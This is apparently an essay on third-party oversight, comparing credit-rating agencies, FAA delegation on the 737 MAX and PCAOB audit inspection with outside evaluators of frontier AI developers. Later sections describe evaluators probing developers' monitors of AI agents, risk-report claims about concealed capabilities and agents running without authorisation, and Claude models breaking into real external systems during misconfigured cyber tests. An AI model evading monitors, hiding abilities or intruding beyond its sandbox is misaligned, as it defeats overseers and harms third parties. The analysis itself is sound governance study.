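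It is less clear how much damage rating shopping did. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had been rated AAA. They found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable ones. However, more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which pure shopping would not predict. The agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They seem to have often matched the more lenient rival, so issuers had less need to hide ratings. A second opinion therefore gives little protection if the firm providing it is competing for the same customer.

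### Why ratings of company debt held up better

Corporate ratings had failures too. All three agencies rated Enron investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and the major agencies still rated Lehman Brothers investment grade on the morning it failed. But the measured bias was far smaller than in CDO ratings. The switch to charging issuers in 1974 and the growth of Fitch each raised corporate ratings by a fraction of a notch on average, while the CDO tranches were rated AAA instead of BBB. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study covering 1997 to 2002, before Fitch had grown much, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflicts of interest.

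Since issuers paid for both kinds of rating, the method of payment can't be the whole explanation. Several differences probably mattered:

- **Public information.** Large companies publish accounts, so an agency can rate them without their help. An issuer of structured products could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information.
- **Concentrated customers.** In a sample of subprime mortgage deals examined by the SEC, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Losing one of them would have hurt an agency much more than losing a typical company.
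- **Design.** A bank could change the size of a tranche until it just qualified for AAA. A manufacturer can't rearrange its factories so easily.
- **Track record.** Agencies had rated companies for decades and could compare their ratings with the defaults that followed. Subprime mortgage securities were too new for this.
- **Shared errors.** A misjudgement about one company affects that company's bonds. A misjudgement about house prices affected thousands of securities at once.

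No study separates these causes, and I would not put much weight on any one alone. But frontier AI looks more like structured products than corporate bonds on nearly all five. There are only a few developers, and they control the information an auditor needs. They can adjust a model before release, each new model is partly a new product, and auditors who rely on the same methods may all miss the same danger. The record of corporate bond ratings therefore gives only weak support for letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

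Bond markets also provide more evidence on which to base a reputation than AI auditing does. Defaults are common enough for investors to learn which ratings were bad, whereas the rarity of AI catastrophes could leave q close to zero.

### Reforms that changed the rules but kept the payer

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies that issuers would pay for ratings upfront, whatever the result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, upfront payment removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for ratings, because they can still hide the ones they dislike. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They add that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so somebody would need to oversee its methods.

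Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which removed references to credit ratings from several laws and required federal agencies to find other measures of creditworthiness to use in their rules. This should have reduced the demand for ratings as licences. But private contracts and investment guidelines still used them, and regulators still needed another way to stop banks and insurers from taking too much risk with other people's money.

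The Act also set out a scheme, known as Section 15E(w), in which the SEC would create a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured product. The issuer would still pay but would no longer choose who gave the first rating. Congress told the SEC to study the scheme and adopt it unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never created the board.

Nobody knows how well the board would have worked. Jeon and Lovo thought it could reduce the conflict of interest and give small agencies a chance to prove themselves, but that issuers could still shop for additional ratings and much would depend on how the board picked agencies. If it assigned work at random for a fixed fee, an agency would have little reason to try hard. If it favoured accurate agencies, it would have to measure accuracy, which takes years for a new security. Gujarat's pollution auditors were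 also assigned at random, but they had back-checks within days and, later, pay that depended on the results.

The reforms that did take effect seem to have achieved little. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in 2015 that the Dodd-Frank Act had not made ratings much more accurate. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies, and *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that many observers doubt whether fear of reputational damage or regulatory penalties is enough to deter the agencies from inflating ratings.

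American insurance regulators went further and stopped using ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against its mortgage securities. In 2009 they hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each residential mortgage security, and they later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. Both firms were private, but the regulators chose them, so an issuer could not shop around for a more favorable estimate.

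Bo Becker, one of the economists who studied Fitch, examined the change with Marcus Opp. They found that the new estimates predicted losses at least as well as ratings did, but that capital requirements fell steeply. The regulators had changed the formula as well as the assessor. Suppose an insurer holds a security with a face value of $100 that will probably pay back $70. If the insurer has already written it down to $65, it expects no further loss and needs very little capital under the new formula, even though the security might pay back only $40. The old requirements had included extra capital to cover such unexpected losses.

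The insurance regulators still use this approach for mortgage securities but rely on ratings for most corporate bonds. Their experience suggests that a public body can buy a decent private assessment when it chooses the assessor. It also shows that protection can weaken even when the assessment is accurate, because the regulated companies have as much interest in how a regulator uses the result as in the result itself.

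## Aircraft certification and company accounts: private checking under public supervision

American insurance regulators got decent estimates from private firms by choosing the firms themselves. In aircraft certification and company accounting, the company chooses and pays its own checker, and the government relies on supervising that checker. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees certify much of their employers' work. Accounting firms audit the companies that hire them, and a public board inspects a sample of those audits. The FAA and the board differ in what they can see and in what they can do about the problems they find.

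### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The two main approvals an aircraft needs are a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA is responsible for both, but it has delegated some of the work for more than 50 years. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegates because it has too few people to check everything and because manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons, and the FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex.

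Under the current scheme, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company, and a unit inside the company does the checking. At Boeing, the unit's members, known at the time of the 737 MAX as authorised representatives, are company employees but are supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate the checking of well-understood, low-risk designs and to check novel or safety-critical ones itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

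US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Good pilots and decades of accident investigation deserve some of the credit, but this record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless. The committee thinks the record also made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### How the 737 MAX software escaped a full review

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

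In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The committee's report describes several points at which the FAA might have looked harder at MCAS before it certified the aircraft in March 2017:

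- **November 2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew about the test told the FAA, and no rule required them to.
- **June 2013.** Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim. An authorised representative agreed.
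- **December 2015.** An authorised representative asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- **March 2016.** Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours later, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the change.
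- **June 2016.** An adviser in Boeing's delegated unit asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not do so in either crash.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version.

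The FAA could have examined MCAS in any detail it liked, but it depended on Boeing to tell it where to look. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes an inspector general's finding that the agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes to older models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. None of the 88 "issue papers" that FAA staff wrote or reviewed on the aircraft's unusual features was specifically about MCAS.

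Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded design many times and that FAA staff had seen it working in test flights. Gates reports that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but that Boeing played it down in briefings to other FAA staff. An international team of regulators found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents. The committee says it is difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone.

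The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, whose report Gates describes, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed gaps in that process, including poor guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft.

Some authorised representatives noticed the right problems but raised them only inside Boeing, which is a different failure from shirking or lenient reporting. They had reason to be cautious. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A duty to report serious concerns directly to the regulator would help, at an AI developer as much as at Boeing, provided that those who reported them kept their jobs.

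Using only government staff would not have removed the pressure. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an internal FAA survey, 56% of staff in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

### Losing the skill to supervise

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, according to Gates, and 25 of them were engineers or technical project managers. Boeing's delegated unit had 1,500 people, so those 25 had an average of 60 each to supervise on top of their own certification work. The House committee cites a 2015 audit which found that the FAA's oversight often identified minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than threats to critical systems. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation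 would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that later spot checks would probably miss unsafe designs.

An agency that delegates because it lacks expertise may become less able to supervise over time. Engineers learn to judge flight-control systems partly by analysing them. If the manufacturer's staff do all the analysis, the agency's engineers get less practice, and ambitious ones have more reason to work for the manufacturer. The agency then has even more reason to delegate the next project.

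The investigations do not prove that this happened at the FAA, because none of them measured its engineers' skill over time. Gates reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, but a lack of information could explain that as well as a lack of skill could. When the FAA finally asked detailed questions in January 2019, it concluded that even an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Still, skill and information are hard to separate, because an experienced engineer who hears that software can move the stabiliser will probably ask how far, how often and what happens when the sensor fails.

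The manufacturer can lose expertise too. In 2024 the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that experience in Boeing's delegated unit was declining as senior staff left or retired. Boeing was once a leader in human factors, the study of how people use machines and make mistakes with them. The panel found that reorganisation, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters had eroded this expertise. An agency that relies on a company's knowledge cannot count on the company to keep paying for it.

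One defence is to keep some of the difficult work in-house, even when a private body could do it more cheaply. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in risky industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do more of the governance and security audits, and of the tests that need only ordinary access to a model. Among other reasons, they cite how severe the risks are and how sensitive the information is. The division would also give public staff regular practice at the work they most need to understand.

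Their comparison also shows that formal responsibility is a poor guide to who does the checking. They rank aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in auditing, yet Boeing's staff handled nearly 90% of the certification tasks on the MAX. They did not measure how effective each system was, so their results are better evidence of how governments arrange audits than of which arrangements work.

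### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to build its own expertise in human factors and to make manufacturers adopt formal systems for managing safety. It also required the expert panel's review of companies with delegated powers and allowed larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff.

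Earlier penalties had been tiny relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. The House committee compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the five years in which most of the violations occurred. The $12 million was about 0.015% of those profits. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports a later settlement of only $1.21 million, over allegations that included pressure on delegated staff.

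The reforms have made the delegated staff somewhat more independent. Boeing changed how it manages them, and the FAA panel found that this reduced the opportunities for interference. But the company could still retaliate against them through their pay or furlough rankings. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's oversight offices were understaffed. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026. One would update the rule for certifying changes to older aircraft, and a weakness in that rule was one reason MCAS escaped scrutiny.

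In January 2024 a panel flew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production of the MAX to 38 a month. The accident is weak evidence against delegation, because the FAA had taken over airworthiness approvals for the MAX in 2019. The aircraft was only a few months old, so government inspectors would have been responsible for its final sign-off. Government and company inspectors alike can miss, in a final check, a fault that occurred earlier in the factory.

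Boeing has since regained those powers. In July, the FAA announced that the company could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing and government inspectors had taken weekly turns issuing the certificates since the previous September, and the FAA said their findings were similar. The agency plans to use the time it saves to look for defects earlier in production. By July, it had also raised the production limit to 47 a month.

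Taking turns was a sensible trial, but it was weaker than a back-check because the two groups inspected different aircraft. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The FAA could also learn little from the trial about rare faults. In a hypothetical example, each group inspects 200 aircraft, one aircraft in 500 has a serious defect, and Boeing's staff miss every such defect. The government inspectors would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting no defective aircraft, in which case the two groups' findings would look the same.

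### Company accounts before and after Enron

Public companies in America also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Before 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. In one of those reviews, Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's auditing practice around the time Andersen's client Enron collapsed.

Enron was an energy company that hid large debts in partnerships it kept out of its accounts. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's staff were found to have shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

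Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by being lenient. But the partners who handled the account depended on it much more. Fear of losing its reputation may therefore not keep an audit firm honest, even when the firm's total profits far exceed any one client's fee. A large AI auditor could have the same problem if its team for one developer does little other work.

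Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made the lead partners on an audit rotate every five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for the audit.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines auditors. A levy on public companies and stockbrokers funds the board, so auditors cannot reduce its income by refusing to cooperate. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

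### How the board inspects an audit

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. A typical inspection works as follows:

1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's completed audits. They pick many of them because the risk of error seems high, and others at random.
2. Within each audit, they concentrate on difficult areas, such as when the company counted its revenue or how it valued its loans.
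3. They read the audit file, which shows what the auditors tested and how they reached their conclusions, and they question the auditors.
4. If they think the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion, they put the problem to the firm in writing and the firm can respond.
5. The board publishes the serious deficiencies without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems.

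The board can also open a disciplinary case, fine the firm or ban it from auditing public companies. The board checks whether the auditors did enough work to justify their conclusions and does not redo the audit, so it can catch a careless audit even when the accounts were right.

| | FAA supervision of the 737 MAX | PCAOB supervision of auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | Boeing | The audited company's independent directors |
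| Who paid the checker | Boeing | The audited company |
| How the supervisor knew where to look | Mostly from what Boeing flagged as new or important | By choosing files itself |
| When it could act | Before the aircraft carried passengers | Usually after investors had received the accounts |
| Strongest power | Refusing to certify the aircraft | Banning the auditor |

In theory, the FAA had the stronger position because it could stop a dangerous product before anyone used it. The PCAOB usually inspects audits too late to prevent bad ones, but auditors can't choose which of their files it reads. Ideally, a supervisor of AI auditors could both delay a release and open any audit file without relying on the developer or the auditor to point out the problem.

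### Whether inspection improves audits

Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in America. Several countries, including China, refused for years to let the board inspect their audit firms. In a 2016 study cited by Stein and colleagues, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

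Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn of possible failure. In a 2017 study, they looked at audits of companies' financial controls. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's work, its auditors became more likely to report weak controls at clients whose accounts contained errors. Audit fees also rose, which suggests the auditors were doing more work.

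A nervous auditor might issue warnings to protect itself, so more warnings are not always better. The 2017 result is more reassuring because the extra reports concerned clients that had made errors. Together, the studies suggest that a credible threat of inspection improves audits even when the client pays, though they cannot show whether public payment would have worked better.

Inspectors still find many bad audits. The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was about 20%. These rates overstate how common deficiencies are because inspectors look for risky audits, and a deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the rates are high for a system that is more than 20 years old.

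The board is independent of auditors but still vulnerable to politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The SEC also controls the board's budget and appointments, so it can weaken the board without a new law. Anyone who wants a similar board for AI would have to consider who could later cut its funding.

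### Good files and good judgement

Many auditors complain that inspections reward paperwork. An inspector who was not present at the audit sees mainly the file, so an auditor may spend hours recording routine steps instead of thinking about whether the client's story makes sense. The worst auditors may learn to write better files without doing better audits. At KPMG, for example, some staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

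Inspectors can reasonably reply that an auditor who must explain in writing why she accepted a client's estimate has to think of a reason, and a colleague can see if it is a poor one. Without a file, nobody could later tell a careful judgement from a guess. The studies also found changes in what auditors told investors, which better paperwork alone would not produce. KPMG's cheating depended on knowing which files to fix, which is a reason to keep the inspectors' selection secret and to lock files soon after an audit ends.

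In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight of AI will begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. AI auditors have one advantage over accountants here, because a computer can automatically save every instruction they give a model and every answer it returns. An inspector could read those logs, repeat some of the tests and see whether the auditor gave up after the model's first few refusals. The logs would be much harder to embellish afterwards than a written explanation, especially if the auditor had to file them with the supervisor each day.

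## Outside evaluators that developers work with by choice

Nobody has the power to open the files of organisations that evaluate frontier AI, as a board inspector can with any audit file. At the end of 2026, developers still decide which evaluators to let in and what to show them, and they often control part of what the evaluators publish. Even so, some published reviews criticise developers bluntly, which is surprising given the history of credit ratings.

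### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and examines whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR publishes a good deal about its finances. It says it relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from frontier developers' employees. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August.

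The developer therefore chooses METR but does not pay it. METR could lose any one developer's cooperation and still pay its staff, whereas Gujarat's auditors generally relied on their clients' fees. As a non-profit, METR also has less to gain from leaving part of its budget unspent.

However, METR has some ties to the AI industry. Developers give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", and it uses this for its own research as well as for evaluations. Some of its donors have also invested in AI companies. They include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, and funders advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. There is no sign that this has affected METR's findings, but a donor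 with shares in a developer could lose money if a report delayed a release.

Hiring also links evaluators to developers. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. A METR researcher may well want a job at a developer one day, as an FAA engineer might want one at Boeing.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the aim as an embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

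Accenture has a more obvious commercial interest than the non-profits. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture can earn money when the models it evaluates succeed. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially, and Accenture would probably pass because of its size. But a large firm's partners can still depend on one client, as some of Arthur Andersen's did on Enron.

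### Access, time and the right to publish

Some engagements still consist of testing a model shortly before its release. METR published evaluations of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Other engagements test a company's internal systems. In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. A contract could not have required the evaluators to think of the attacks that exposed these weaknesses, even if it had required them to spend the time.

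Anthropic's October arrangement is even more generous, giving six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people are a tiny team for inspecting a frontier developer, even though they are a large commitment for METR, whose website lists 27 technical staff below its leadership.

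The arrangement is slightly awkward by Anthropic's own standards. The company says evaluators should also be operationally independent of it, but an evaluator who works at its desks and on its computers depends on it in practice. Without the arrangement, though, evaluators would know much less.

Developers have gradually given up some control over publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. By the following spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined a METR exercise whose results they could not block. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside those companies could start operating without permission. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic also cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October terms.

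Losing the veto did not mean that more of the evidence reached the public:

| METR's work in 2026 | Could a developer block publication? | What developers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise, spring | No | Little that mattered to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted |
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, May | Yes | Nothing |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Yes | Nothing |
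| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | No | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, because faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous as well as bad for Anthropic's business. But a developer could also use it as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

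The depth of access probably explains the pattern. The October review drew on a document that Anthropic had written for outside readers, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data. The right to redact matters more when an evaluator sees more. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where they might have disagreed.

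Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. Developers would then find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. In effect, public evidence would let anyone do part of a back-check for free. She concedes that trade secrets make full transparency impossible, and that when METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it explained its methods but didn't share the instructions it had given to AI models.

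### One engagement: Anthropic's case on misalignment

In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. More than 60 of its 186 pages deal with misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the danger that a model trusted with important work pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

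METR's task was to review that section. Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, which fit together as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal (claim 1).
2. Anthropic already knows of some misalignment, but expects little harm from it (claim 2).
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic expects little harm from the kind that appears only in certain situations (claims 3 and 4).
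4. If Anthropic is wrong about this, its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident about hidden misalignment of the general kind, where it calls success only "somewhat likely" (claims 5 and 6).
5. Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low (claims 7 and 8).

The layers are meant to back one another up. Misalignment matters less if the models are too weak to do much damage, and the models' strength matters less if the safeguards are good.

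METR worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

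METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters as much as the agreement itself. Good safeguards might still protect people from next year's model, but limited capabilities will not, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. Someone who read only that METR agreed would miss that the agreement could soon no longer hold.

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review. It commented on a draft, and METR then made small changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusion. However, Anthropic left some examples in the internal report out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers who haven't seen them can't judge how much weaker.

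A contract could have required a verdict on each of the eight claims, with reasons. It is hard to see how it could have required METR to work out which claims the argument most depended on, or to ask whether Anthropic's methods would have given the same reassuring answer if the risk had been higher. Nor could it have required anyone to notice that a few examples did not fit the general description of the monitoring. A lazier reviewer could have checked only that each claim had some support and then agreed that the risk was low.

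Even a careful reader of a developer's report cannot find what the developer left out or never knew. The same August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is. METR was not reviewing that section, but it could not have found a similar gap in the monitoring of misaligned agents without access to the systems themselves, which its reviewers did not have.

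The engagement was also Anthropic's choice. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The August report does include a second opinion from Claude on the misalignment section. That might catch mistakes with little effort, but it would be strange to treat it as independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

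### Testing claims or looking for problems

Apollo's Monika_j and Hobbhahn disagree with METR's Cotra about what an evaluator inside a developer should do. They would have the evaluator test whether specific claims are true, and they propose six about the monitoring of AI agents. One is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had started running without authorisation.

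Cotra doubts that developers' claims are precise enough to verify, and adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risk and inventing ways to test them.

With Apollo's approach, a contract can list the claims, which makes it easier for someone else to see whether the evaluator has covered them all. Testing the coverage claim could be close to counting. The detection claim is much harder to test, because an evaluator has to invent ways for an agent to escape notice, and a weak attempt would make the monitor look good. Cotra's approach depends even more on effort that nobody can specify, but it could find a danger that nobody had made a claim about. For now, it seems sensible to pay for both and to expect Apollo's approach to become more useful as the claims improve.

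### What a harsh report costs the evaluator

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor, and the supervisor has legal recourse if the bank refuses to hand over a document.

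Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. He credits METR for its candour, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it.

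He is right about the authority, but the evidence on candour is more favourable to METR. In May, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research alongside an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, and METR published another critical review within the week.

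There is no well-documented case of a developer dropping an evaluator because of a harsh report. This is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator that expected to lose access might soften its report, leaving no retaliation to document. METR is also unusually hard to punish because it is well known and well funded, and dropping it after Amodei's public commitment would make news. A small evaluator would lack this protection, and its access could lapse unnoticed.

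Working with several developers at once may help an evaluator. In the four-company exercise, METR could compare what the companies showed it, and a company that withdrew would have stood out.

### Conflicts and errors on record

The clearest known conflict of interest involves FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models, which the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until after OpenAI's announcement.

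Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch was holding back some problems as a check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different, it probably used less computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

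There is no evidence that the funding distorted a result. But people read the first score without knowing that the company being measured had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. A rule requiring disclosure would have fixed this with little effort, but the contract prohibited it.

A more dangerous failure came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. In this work, the partner supplied tests in which Claude attacked simulated targets, and did not judge whether Anthropic was safe. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models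 were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the released versions.

Calling this shirking would require evidence that somebody skipped a check to save money. It is also a poor example of non-contractible quality, because a contract could easily have required the test machines to be cut off from the internet, and anyone could have checked by trying to open a web page. One of the incidents dates from January, so Anthropic apparently did not notice the problem for months.

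The way that incident emerged is more encouraging, because preparing to share records with an outside evaluator exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. While assembling records for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and it went on to find the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

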